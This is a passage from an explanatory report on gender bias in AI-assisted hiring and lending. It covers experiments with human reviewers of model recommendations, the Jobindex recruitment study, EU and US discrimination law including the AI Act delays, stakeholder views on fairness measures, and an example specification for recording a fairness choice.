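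Part of the reason is that the simpler model was more biased to begin with, but people also trusted it more when it was wrong. In the surgeon task, they accepted 81% of its mistaken recommendations, compared with 65% of the neural network's and 56% of the random program's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to make sense of a model that relies on individual words, but this is a guess, since the workers saw only the recommendations. The simpler model made people more biased, but it also made them more accurate. They picked 74% of the surgeons correctly with it, compared with 68% with the neural network and 61% alone.

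An employer has to test the model together with the people who will use it, because it can't predict the result from testing the model alone.

### Recruiters who could search for more candidates

The largest study, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, examined real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can check or skip. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and about 1.35 million contacts.

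The study takes the share of women's CVs that recruiters or the software selected and divides it by the corresponding share for men. At a ratio of 1, women and men have the same chance of being selected. At 0.85, a woman with a CV in the database is 15% less likely than a man to hear from a recruiter.

| Candidates | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
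| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.85 |
| Of these, found on the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

For the first row, the study took the AI's highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, as many as the recruiters had contacted. These are roughly the people the software would have contacted if Jobindex had let it act by itself.

The study concludes that recruiters and AI together gave the fairest results. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 only weakly supports this, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. If they skipped the list more often for jobs in which they usually contact fewer women, the second row would be lower than the third even if the AI had no effect. Jobindex could test whether the AI has an effect by hiding the list for a random half of its vacancies.

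The comparison between recruiters and software is more convincing. In the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the AI's top picks and 0.85 among the candidates the recruiters finally contacted. Both groups came from the same vacancies and database and had the same number of candidates, so a different mix of jobs can't explain the improvement.

Every ratio may be below 1 partly because of the mix of jobs. The study compares the people recruiters contacted with everyone whose CV was online, not with the people qualified for each job. As with the Berkeley admissions, if most of the vacancies were in fields where more men than women work, recruiters could treat men and women in each field alike and still contact a smaller share of women overall.

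This can't be the whole explanation at Jobindex, because in about 85% of the 87 job categories studied, men were still more likely than women to be contacted. The ratio of women's chances to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 for childcare workers, but 1.39 for executives and 2.43 for medical secretaries. Differences in experience within a category could account for some of these gaps. The study doesn't show whether using the AI's list narrowed them.

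It is also unclear how the recruiters improved on the software, since Jobindex hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from them. The study suggests that they may have been aiming for variety, consciously or not, but they would have had to guess gender from the rest of the CV. They may instead have seen value in careers that the software underrated. Jobindex had trained it on candidates' replies to earlier approaches, and the study suggests that this data may date from a time when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

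The more attention recruiters gave to candidates, the more equal the results became. Among recruiters who checked the list, the ratio was 0.73 for candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.78 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. More balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies. But Jobindex rarely learns whom its clients hire, so nobody knows whether the more equal contacts led to more equal hiring.

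### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences between the studies.

| Study | What reviewers chose | Could they see gender or race? | What they gained from a good choice | Could they look beyond the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | One of two applicants | Gender and nationality | Higher pay | No |
| Wilson and colleagues | Three of five CVs | Race | Nothing, as the fee was fixed | No |
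| Peng and colleagues | Four of eight biographies | Gender, from the wording | Nothing, as the pay was hourly | No |
| *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* | About 23 people per vacancy | No, though they might guess gender | More positive replies from candidates | Yes |

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between the 55% in the European experiment and the 90% in the American one. Wilson and colleagues gave people four equally good candidates, so the recommendation could break the tie, much as a name can when a language model has to choose between two equal CVs. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, so they had their own reasons to prefer one.

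Time pressure may also matter. Wilson and colleagues gave the American participants less than a minute for each CV to imitate the pressure of real screening, and copying the recommendation is the quickest way to finish. Jobindex recruiters saw summaries of 106 people per vacancy on average and opened 24 of the CVs. The company told them to spend less time on each vacancy when they were busy. The researchers think this could explain why the ratio varied from month to month, but they did not test it directly.

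The European professionals earned more if their applicant performed well, but nothing for treating men and women equally. Pay of this kind gives reviewers a reason to correct an inaccurate model, but not one whose bias happens to predict performance, as it did here, where the generic models were more accurate. The Americans lost nothing by following the model, however biased it was.

Being able to search also lets reviewers add qualified candidates whom the model left out. If a model leaves every qualified woman off the list, a reviewer who may only accept or reject the people on it cannot add them. At Jobindex, the candidates whom recruiters found themselves after reading the list were the most gender-balanced group.

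A reviewer who can see an applicant's gender can notice that a model is marking women down, but the reviewer's own preferences can also influence the decision. Jobindex stopped showing gender in 2021, before this study began, so there are no figures on what difference that made. None of the studies changed these conditions one at a time, so any of the conditions might matter less than it seems.

### What reviewers said they lacked

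Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the professionals, who asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, the reasons behind each grade, and more information about the applicants, such as a full CV. They also wanted to know how their choices had turned out, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether they or the model had been right.

Most interviewees did not know whether their own company had any organised way of preventing discrimination by its AI systems. When fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they generally sided with the employer. One German banker told the interviewers, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." A reviewer with this view won't override a profitable recommendation for being discriminatory unless the bank makes clear that it wants reviewers to do so.

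The professionals believed they were better than a model at judging individual cases. Their choices in the experiment don't support this, but they had little chance to show it because they saw only six facts about each applicant. Gaudeul and colleagues also point out that their display may have misled people by showing a separate grade for each characteristic. This made it look as if the model simply added up the grades, when it could also take combinations of characteristics into account.

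EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the project, recommends setting guidelines for overrides, monitoring the results continuously, and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. The full report adds that reviewers should be able to record their reasons for an override. The researchers did not test these proposals, which respond to what the professionals said.

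### Ways to improve review

The evidence best supports correcting the model before anyone uses it. The European professionals followed the fair and unfair models equally often, so the model's fairness affected their decisions more than their own vigilance did. In Washington, too, people treated the groups equally when the recommendations were unbiased.

Telling reviewers about the bias is not enough to make them correct it. The professionals with the generic model had read a warning and could see on the screen that the model gave men a better grade for being men. Other research on explanations also has mixed results. Wilson and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation.

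Training people to spot bias may work better. In an experiment with German and Turkish candidates, cited by Wilson and colleagues, people relied less on the recommendations once they noticed the bias. Such training should cover bias in both directions, since the Washington participants resisted only the familiar kind. This matters for gender because many recent language models favour women, and a recruiter who expects software to be biased against women may not notice this.

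Wilson and colleagues tested one possible aid, an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, here racial groups with high or low status. Some companies use it in training on unconscious bias. Half of the participants took the test before choosing candidates, and the rest took it afterwards. Selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype was about 13% higher among those who took it first, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and people's scores did not predict their choices. If there is a real effect, it may come simply from reminding people about stereotypes just before they decide.

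An employer can also give reviewers a list with equal numbers of men and women. In an earlier experiment cited in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, such lists reduced gender bias in some occupations, but in others the reviewers' own preferences were strong enough to bring it back. Letting reviewers search beyond the list looks promising at Jobindex, though only a randomised trial could show that it reduces gender bias.

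Whichever of these an employer tries, it should save both the model's recommendation and the reviewer's final decision, and compare the selection rates of men and women at each stage. In the invented example with 40 men and 40 women, the comparison would show that the gap appeared during the review. The employer could then ask why the reviewer turned down the 12 women and four men. If it also hides the recommendation from reviewers in a random sample of cases, it can learn how they decide without the model.

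## How far does the law settle the choice, and who makes the rest of it?

The law settles only part of the choice. In Europe and the United States, an employer may not give a woman a lower score because she is a woman, and a neutral rule that excludes more women than men can also be unlawful. But neither legal system specifies which fairness measure designers must use, and European courts have never fixed how large a gap between women and men must be to matter legally. The organisation that uses the model makes those choices first, and a judge may review them years later.

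### Why European judges decide case by case

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that nobody can turn European equality law into a fixed test for a computer to run. A woman who claims indirect discrimination must show that a rule puts women at a "particular disadvantage" compared with men in a similar situation. The employer must then show that the disadvantage has nothing to do with gender, or justify the rule.

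Judges have to decide whom to compare. The EU's Court of Justice rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the disputed rule applied throughout Germany. In another case, a German court accepted figures from Bavaria alone because the rule covered only Bavarian civil servants. For an online hiring tool, judges could compare men and women among everyone the advert might have reached, all applicants or only qualified applicants, and each choice may give a different gap.

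They also have to decide how large a disparity counts. The Court uses phrases such as "considerably more" women and rarely gives a number. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), British workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. The Court said this difference did not seem considerable. In two cases about part-time workers, it found a disadvantage because about 87% of them were women. One of its legal advisers thought 60% would probably be too few. A smaller gap can be enough if it has lasted for years.

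The Court does not even use the same calculation in every case. In *Seymour-Smith* it said the best approach was to compare the shares of men who can and cannot meet a condition with the same shares for women. In other cases it looked only at the people who lost out, although it also had figures for those who did not.

Finally, national courts decide on the facts of each case whether the employer's reason for a rule is good enough. The rule must serve a legitimate aim, and the employer must have no less discriminatory way of achieving it.

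*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* describes a pension case that shows why a number cannot replace this judgement. A man complained that a cut to certain large pensions affected mostly older men. The Court's adviser reasoned that men held most of these pensions because they earned more and filled more management posts, so the cut did not make that inequality worse and needed less justification. If women had made up the same share of those affected, the cut might have needed more justification, but a program that receives only the percentages cannot tell the two cases apart.

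The argument shows that a program cannot give a legal verdict in advance, but a program can still calculate gaps and apply a limit that people have set. European legislators could also publish a numerical guideline, as American agencies did. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think European law's flexibility is deliberate and valuable, because the harm and its history differ from case to case. They concede that it also lets a company pick whichever measure makes its system look best.

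### Statistics for a judge to interpret

They propose that organisations report conditional demographic disparity and leave the verdict to the courts. This measure compares women's share of those rejected with their share of those selected, among applicants who are alike in some chosen respect. In the Berkeley admissions data, women made up 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted, which looks like discrimination. Adjusted for department, the figures are 40% and 42%. A judge who sees both pairs of figures can decide whether the university was entitled to treat the departments separately.

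Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell prefer this to a test they find implicit in many rulings, which detects a disadvantage only if women are most of the losers and a minority of the winners. Suppose a firm has 100 male and 10 female engineers, and a new promotion rule excludes a tenth of the men and all of the women. Women are only half of the 20 people excluded, so the test detects no disadvantage. It therefore protects women least in occupations where they are the smallest share of workers. The test also fails to flag Berkeley's overall figures.

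One weakness of conditional demographic disparity is that someone must choose what to hold constant. Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues (2023) tried the measure on three datasets in *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*, holding constant previous convictions, education and university grades. They called these choices arbitrary because they had no legal or subject experts to consult. They partly followed earlier advice to look for a factor that correlates with both the protected attribute and the outcome, since such a factor might explain the gap without discrimination. But a discriminatory proxy has the same two correlations. For example, part-time work correlates with being a woman and with missing promotion, and many of the court cases were about this pattern.

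An organisation can reduce this problem by publishing the gap with and without each condition, so that a judge can see how much each one changes it. It should not test every possible condition, because some will show a gap by chance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommend a weighted average over all groups unless there was already a reason to suspect a particular group. But in such an average, a department biased against women can cancel out one biased against men.

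The condition may be biased, for example if the employer holds constant performance ratings given by managers who underrate women. The employer also controls the data. In an Irish case and a German case, the Court ruled that job or course applicants had no right to see other applicants' files, though it accepted that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the organisation. The proposal would help most if a regulator could require the report before anyone sued.

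In their later paper, Wachter and colleagues add that an organisation relying on a "bias preserving" measure, such as equalised odds, may have to justify its results in court. But this is their interpretation of the law's purpose. No European statute requires an organisation to compare selection rates instead.

### What European law says about using gender

The rules on direct discrimination are much firmer. They bind even an employer with good intentions, unless a listed exception applies, such as a job that genuinely requires a man. They also cover some proxies for sex. The Court treats rejecting a woman for being pregnant as direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. But it treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits as indirect discrimination, which an employer can try to justify.

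Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool could have counted as either direct or indirect discrimination. *Algorithmic Unfairness* suggests that marking down graduates of all-women's colleges might have been direct discrimination, because hardly any men attend them. In that case, Amazon could not have defended the tool by showing that it predicted well. If a court had treated it as indirect discrimination, Amazon could have argued that the tool was accurate, and the applicants would have had to show that the records used to measure its accuracy were biased.

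In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the Court decided that even a correct statistical difference between men and women does not justify charging them different insurance premiums. An EU directive had let countries allow different premiums if reliable data showed that sex affected the risk. The Court struck out this exception because it had no end date and could postpone equal treatment indefinitely. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer men and women the same premiums and benefits on new contracts.

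The ruling helped and harmed both sexes. Young women lost the cheaper car insurance they had received for driving more safely, while women buying a pension no longer received lower monthly payments on the grounds that women live longer. As in the lending studies, a rule of identical treatment can make the lower-risk group subsidise the other, and the Court accepted that consequence. Insurers may still use factors that affect the risk in their own right, such as a car's engine size, even if these correlate with gender.

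European law is weaker when two characteristics combine. In *Parris* (2016) the Court refused to recognise discrimination based on age and sexual orientation together unless the claimant could prove discrimination based on one of them alone. By the same reasoning, a model that rejects older women might be lawful if it treats women as a whole and older people as a whole fairly.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output) and override them. Employers and lenders must assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Experiments with human reviewers suggest that these requirements won't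 be enough to make decisions fair.

These duties do not apply yet. Many high-risk obligations were due in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it came into force in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for hiring, credit and similar uses as 2 December 2027. The delay doesn't affect equality law, so an employer that uses a discriminatory model can already lose in court.

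The amendments also changed the rules on using personal data to detect bias. European privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a new Article 4a allows developers to use such data to find and correct bias if artificial or anonymised data would not work. They must secure the data, limit its reuse and delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this permission now covers all AI systems, and legislators rejected a proposal to relax the requirement that such use be strictly necessary.

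Gender is not one of the special categories, so a European employer can record it under the ordinary privacy rules, which still require a lawful purpose and reasonable safeguards. Article 4a matters when the employer wants to know whether its model disadvantages women from an ethnic minority or women with disabilities.

### What American law says

American law on job discrimination also has two main parts. The first, disparate treatment, means intentionally treating someone differently because of sex or another protected attribute. An employer can do this without being hostile to women. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a Los Angeles employer could not make women pay more than men into its pension fund, even though women live longer on average.

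Disparate impact resembles indirect discrimination. An applicant must show that a particular practice, such as a test, excludes more women than men. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less effect on women.

American courts rely on statistics far more than European ones. The best-known guideline is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies published in 1978:

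impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose an employer hires 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. The rates are 30% and 21%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. If the employer had hired 24 women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

The rule is a screening test and does not decide a case. Under the same guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if few people applied. The result also depends on whether one compares success rates or failure rates. If an employer accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, which passes easily, but women are rejected five times as often. In *Seymour-Smith* the ratio would have been 0.89, although women were 38% more likely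 than men to lack protection against unfair dismissal.

American law also limits how an employer may close a gap. Since 1991 it has been illegal to adjust employment test scores by sex, or to use different cut-offs for men and women. Hardt, Price and Srebro's separate cut-offs would therefore probably be unlawful in American hiring, even if they equalised the error rates.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and requires agencies to give enforcement low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

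The order did not repeal the law, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main statute on job discrimination in 1991 and a president cannot remove it by order. A rejected applicant can still sue, but she has to find the money for lawyers and statisticians without a federal agency's help. States also have their own laws. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in hiring.

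The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating based on sex or marital status. The regulation that implements it requires mortgage lenders to ask for applicants' sex so that officials can monitor the lenders, but generally forbids other consumer lenders from asking. One exception lets a lender collect this information to test its own compliance. In November 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator proposed declaring that the act does not cover disparate impact.

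New York City instead requires disclosure. Since July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated hiring tool has had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

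The city's law has no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.60 for women can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could then cite it in a discrimination case. Employers also decide for themselves whether they rely on a tool heavily enough to need an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it didn't apply to them.

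### Measuring a gap without acting on gender

The law may let an organisation record people's gender to check its model but forbid it to use that information to change anyone's result.

| Decision | May the organisation record gender? | May it use gender to change a person's result? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring in the EU | Yes, under ordinary privacy rules | Only for limited positive action |
| Insurance in the EU | Yes, for internal purposes | Not for premiums or benefits |
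| Hiring in the US | Yes | Not by adjusting test scores or cut-offs |
| Consumer credit in the US | Required for mortgages, otherwise mostly forbidden | No |

European courts allow somewhat more than American ones. Where women are under-represented, an employer may prefer a woman to an equally qualified man if it considers each man's circumstances. It may not automatically prefer a less qualified woman. A lower cut-off for all women would be hard to justify under that rule unless the employer could show that the model's scores understate women's qualifications.

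The rules conflict most sharply in American consumer lending. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied was not supposed to ask for gender, although it needed that information to detect that it was overcharging women. It also could not lawfully use gender to correct the prices.

Employers can avoid much of the conflict by giving gender data to an auditor and withholding it from the model and the recruiters. The auditor can report that one version of a model has a smaller gender gap than another equally accurate version, or that a feature disadvantages women without improving predictions. The employer then changes the model for all applicants. Using gender to judge the model rather than an individual applicant is much easier to defend in court.

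This is best done before any applicant has a score. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about race, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who passed, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been illegal. An employer that discovers a gap only after ranking its applicants may face the same accusation if it throws out the ranking.

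In Europe, privacy rules also require developers to delete special-category data once they have corrected a bias, but a correction can stop working when the applicants change, as it did in Amsterdam. A company that wants to keep checking how its model treats minority women will have to collect the data again for each check and show each time that the data is necessary.

### What job seekers, recruiters and the public consider fair

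Since the law leaves several measures open, an organisation could ask the people its decisions affect. Kaya and Bogers did this at Jobindex, the Danish job portal where Kaya works, for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). They interviewed ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five representatives of hiring companies.

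The interviewers began by asking what fairness in hiring meant. Most people said that everyone with the right qualifications should have the same chance, whatever their gender, age or origin. The interviewers then described a search for a well-paid IT manager in which all the top results were men. Some people thought this was unfair. Others assumed that the men were better qualified or that the recruiter's search terms explained it, and several pointed out that most people in IT are men.

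Finally, the interviewers asked how to judge a list of 20 qualified candidates. Many people now compared groups. One recruiter said a list with 18 women would be a problem if half the pool of suitable candidates were men. A job seeker thought a list of nurses should contain more women because most nurses are women. Kaya and Bogers conclude that conditional demographic parity, with qualifications as the condition, comes closest to what people wanted. Only one of the 40 people interviewed fully supported equal quotas, though a company representative thought they might be necessary in some fields.

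The interview itself may partly explain the shift from individuals to groups. After people had given their own definition of fairness, the interviewers read out another, which described systems that "perform differently for different groups". The interviewers also didn't ask people to choose between competing formulas. Kaya and Bogers matched the answers to the formulas afterwards, so we don't know how many of the 40 would still prefer conditional demographic parity after seeing its drawbacks.

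The sample also represents women's views poorly, because seven of the nine job seekers were men. Most of the companies that Kaya and Bogers approached lacked the time or interest to take part. In a separate survey of 246 job seekers, 30% said they had been treated unfairly while looking for work. They blamed age more often than gender, so an employer that checks only for gender bias would miss a more common complaint.

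People who agree that qualifications should matter disagree about what counts as one. One sales employee counted personality, and another counted fitting in with the company's culture. Company representatives admitted that they had sometimes hired people who resembled the existing team. Some of Jobindex's customers had asked for no women with small children, or no women of an age to take maternity leave. If an employer can count such preferences as qualifications, it can satisfy conditional demographic parity and still exclude most women. Kaya and Bogers add that even genuine qualifications may reflect unequal opportunities earlier in life.

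Surveys of the wider public don't support a single measure either. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause repeatedly showed people two sets of predictions, about reoffending or about skin cancer, and asked which was more discriminatory. The answers fitted demographic parity better than any measure based on errors. Saxena and colleagues, in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), asked Americans how to divide a loan between two applicants. The most popular answer was to divide it in proportion to how likely each was to repay, so here people wanted the outcome to depend on the prediction.

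People also care about who decides. Kaya and Bogers cite four experiments by Lavanchy and colleagues in which people imagining themselves as applicants considered hiring by an algorithm less fair than hiring by a person, whether or not an algorithm helped that person. Because this preference concerns the procedure, it could lead people to choose a biased recruiter over a model that treats men and women more equally.

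Public opinion is useful evidence about which explanations applicants will accept, but it cannot settle the choice on its own. Equality law exists partly because majorities have often been content with unfair treatment of others. People can also be consulted without getting to decide, as happened when Amsterdam continued with Smart Check against the advice of its benefit recipients' council.

### Who should decide

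If nobody else makes the choice, developers do. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell object that developers have no democratic mandate to decide how much inequality the public should tolerate.

Legislators and regulators do have that mandate, and they are best placed to set limits that every organisation must respect. They can't write a sensible comparison for every job, because that requires knowing details such as whether a warehouse worker really needs to lift 25 kilograms. The managers who run the hiring or lending know such details and can change the job or the product as well as the model. But they have an interest in choosing a measure that their system already passes.

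*Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe, recommends involving outside bodies in testing before, during and after a system's use. These include civil society groups, human rights institutions and equality bodies, which are public agencies that help victims of discrimination. These outside bodies can do little without information. When French campaigners asked how the family benefits agency scored recipients for the risk of fraud, they received the code of former models and a list of variables with parts blacked out.

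A reasonable division is for the law to set the limits, senior managers to choose within them after hearing from the people affected, and someone outside the organisation to check the results. Developers should use the organisation's own data to explain how each option would affect men and women.

### Writing the choice down

Managers should write down their choice before they see which measure makes the model look best. The table gives an example specification for a fictional European company that uses a model to shortlist software developers.

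| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups | Women and men; women over 45 separately; non-binary applicants when there are enough to compare |
| Measure | Share of applicants invited to interview |
| Comparison | Applicants who pass the same programming test, with the figures for all applicants alongside |
| Tolerated gap | Women's rate at least 90% of men's, over at least 1,000 women and 1,000 men |
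| Reasons | Managers' ratings may understate women's work, so error rates based on them would be unreliable |
| Responsible person | The head of recruitment, by name, who can suspend the model |
| Review date | Every six months, and whenever the supplier changes the model |

Whoever sets the tolerated gap must also set a minimum number of applicants, because invitation rates in small samples vary widely by chance. If the model invites half of all men and half of all women in the long run, women would still fall below the 90% limit in nearly a quarter of batches with 100 applicants of each sex. With 1,000 of each, this would happen in about one batch in a hundred. A small company may have to combine several years of applications or test the model on invented CVs.

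The company chose the 90% limit itself, and the limit gives it no legal protection. A European judge could find a smaller gap unlawful if it had lasted for years, or accept a larger one that the company could justify. But the judge could see why the company chose its comparison, and a rejected woman would know what to challenge.

The reasons are the most important entry, because they show when the choice has gone out of date. If the company replaces managers' ratings with a reliable measure of performance, it no longer has its reason for ignoring error rates, and the responsible person should reconsider the fairness measure. The document should also record who objected and why the managers overruled them. It should specify what happens when the gap exceeds the limit, since a manager who has to invent a response then will be tempted to change the limit instead.
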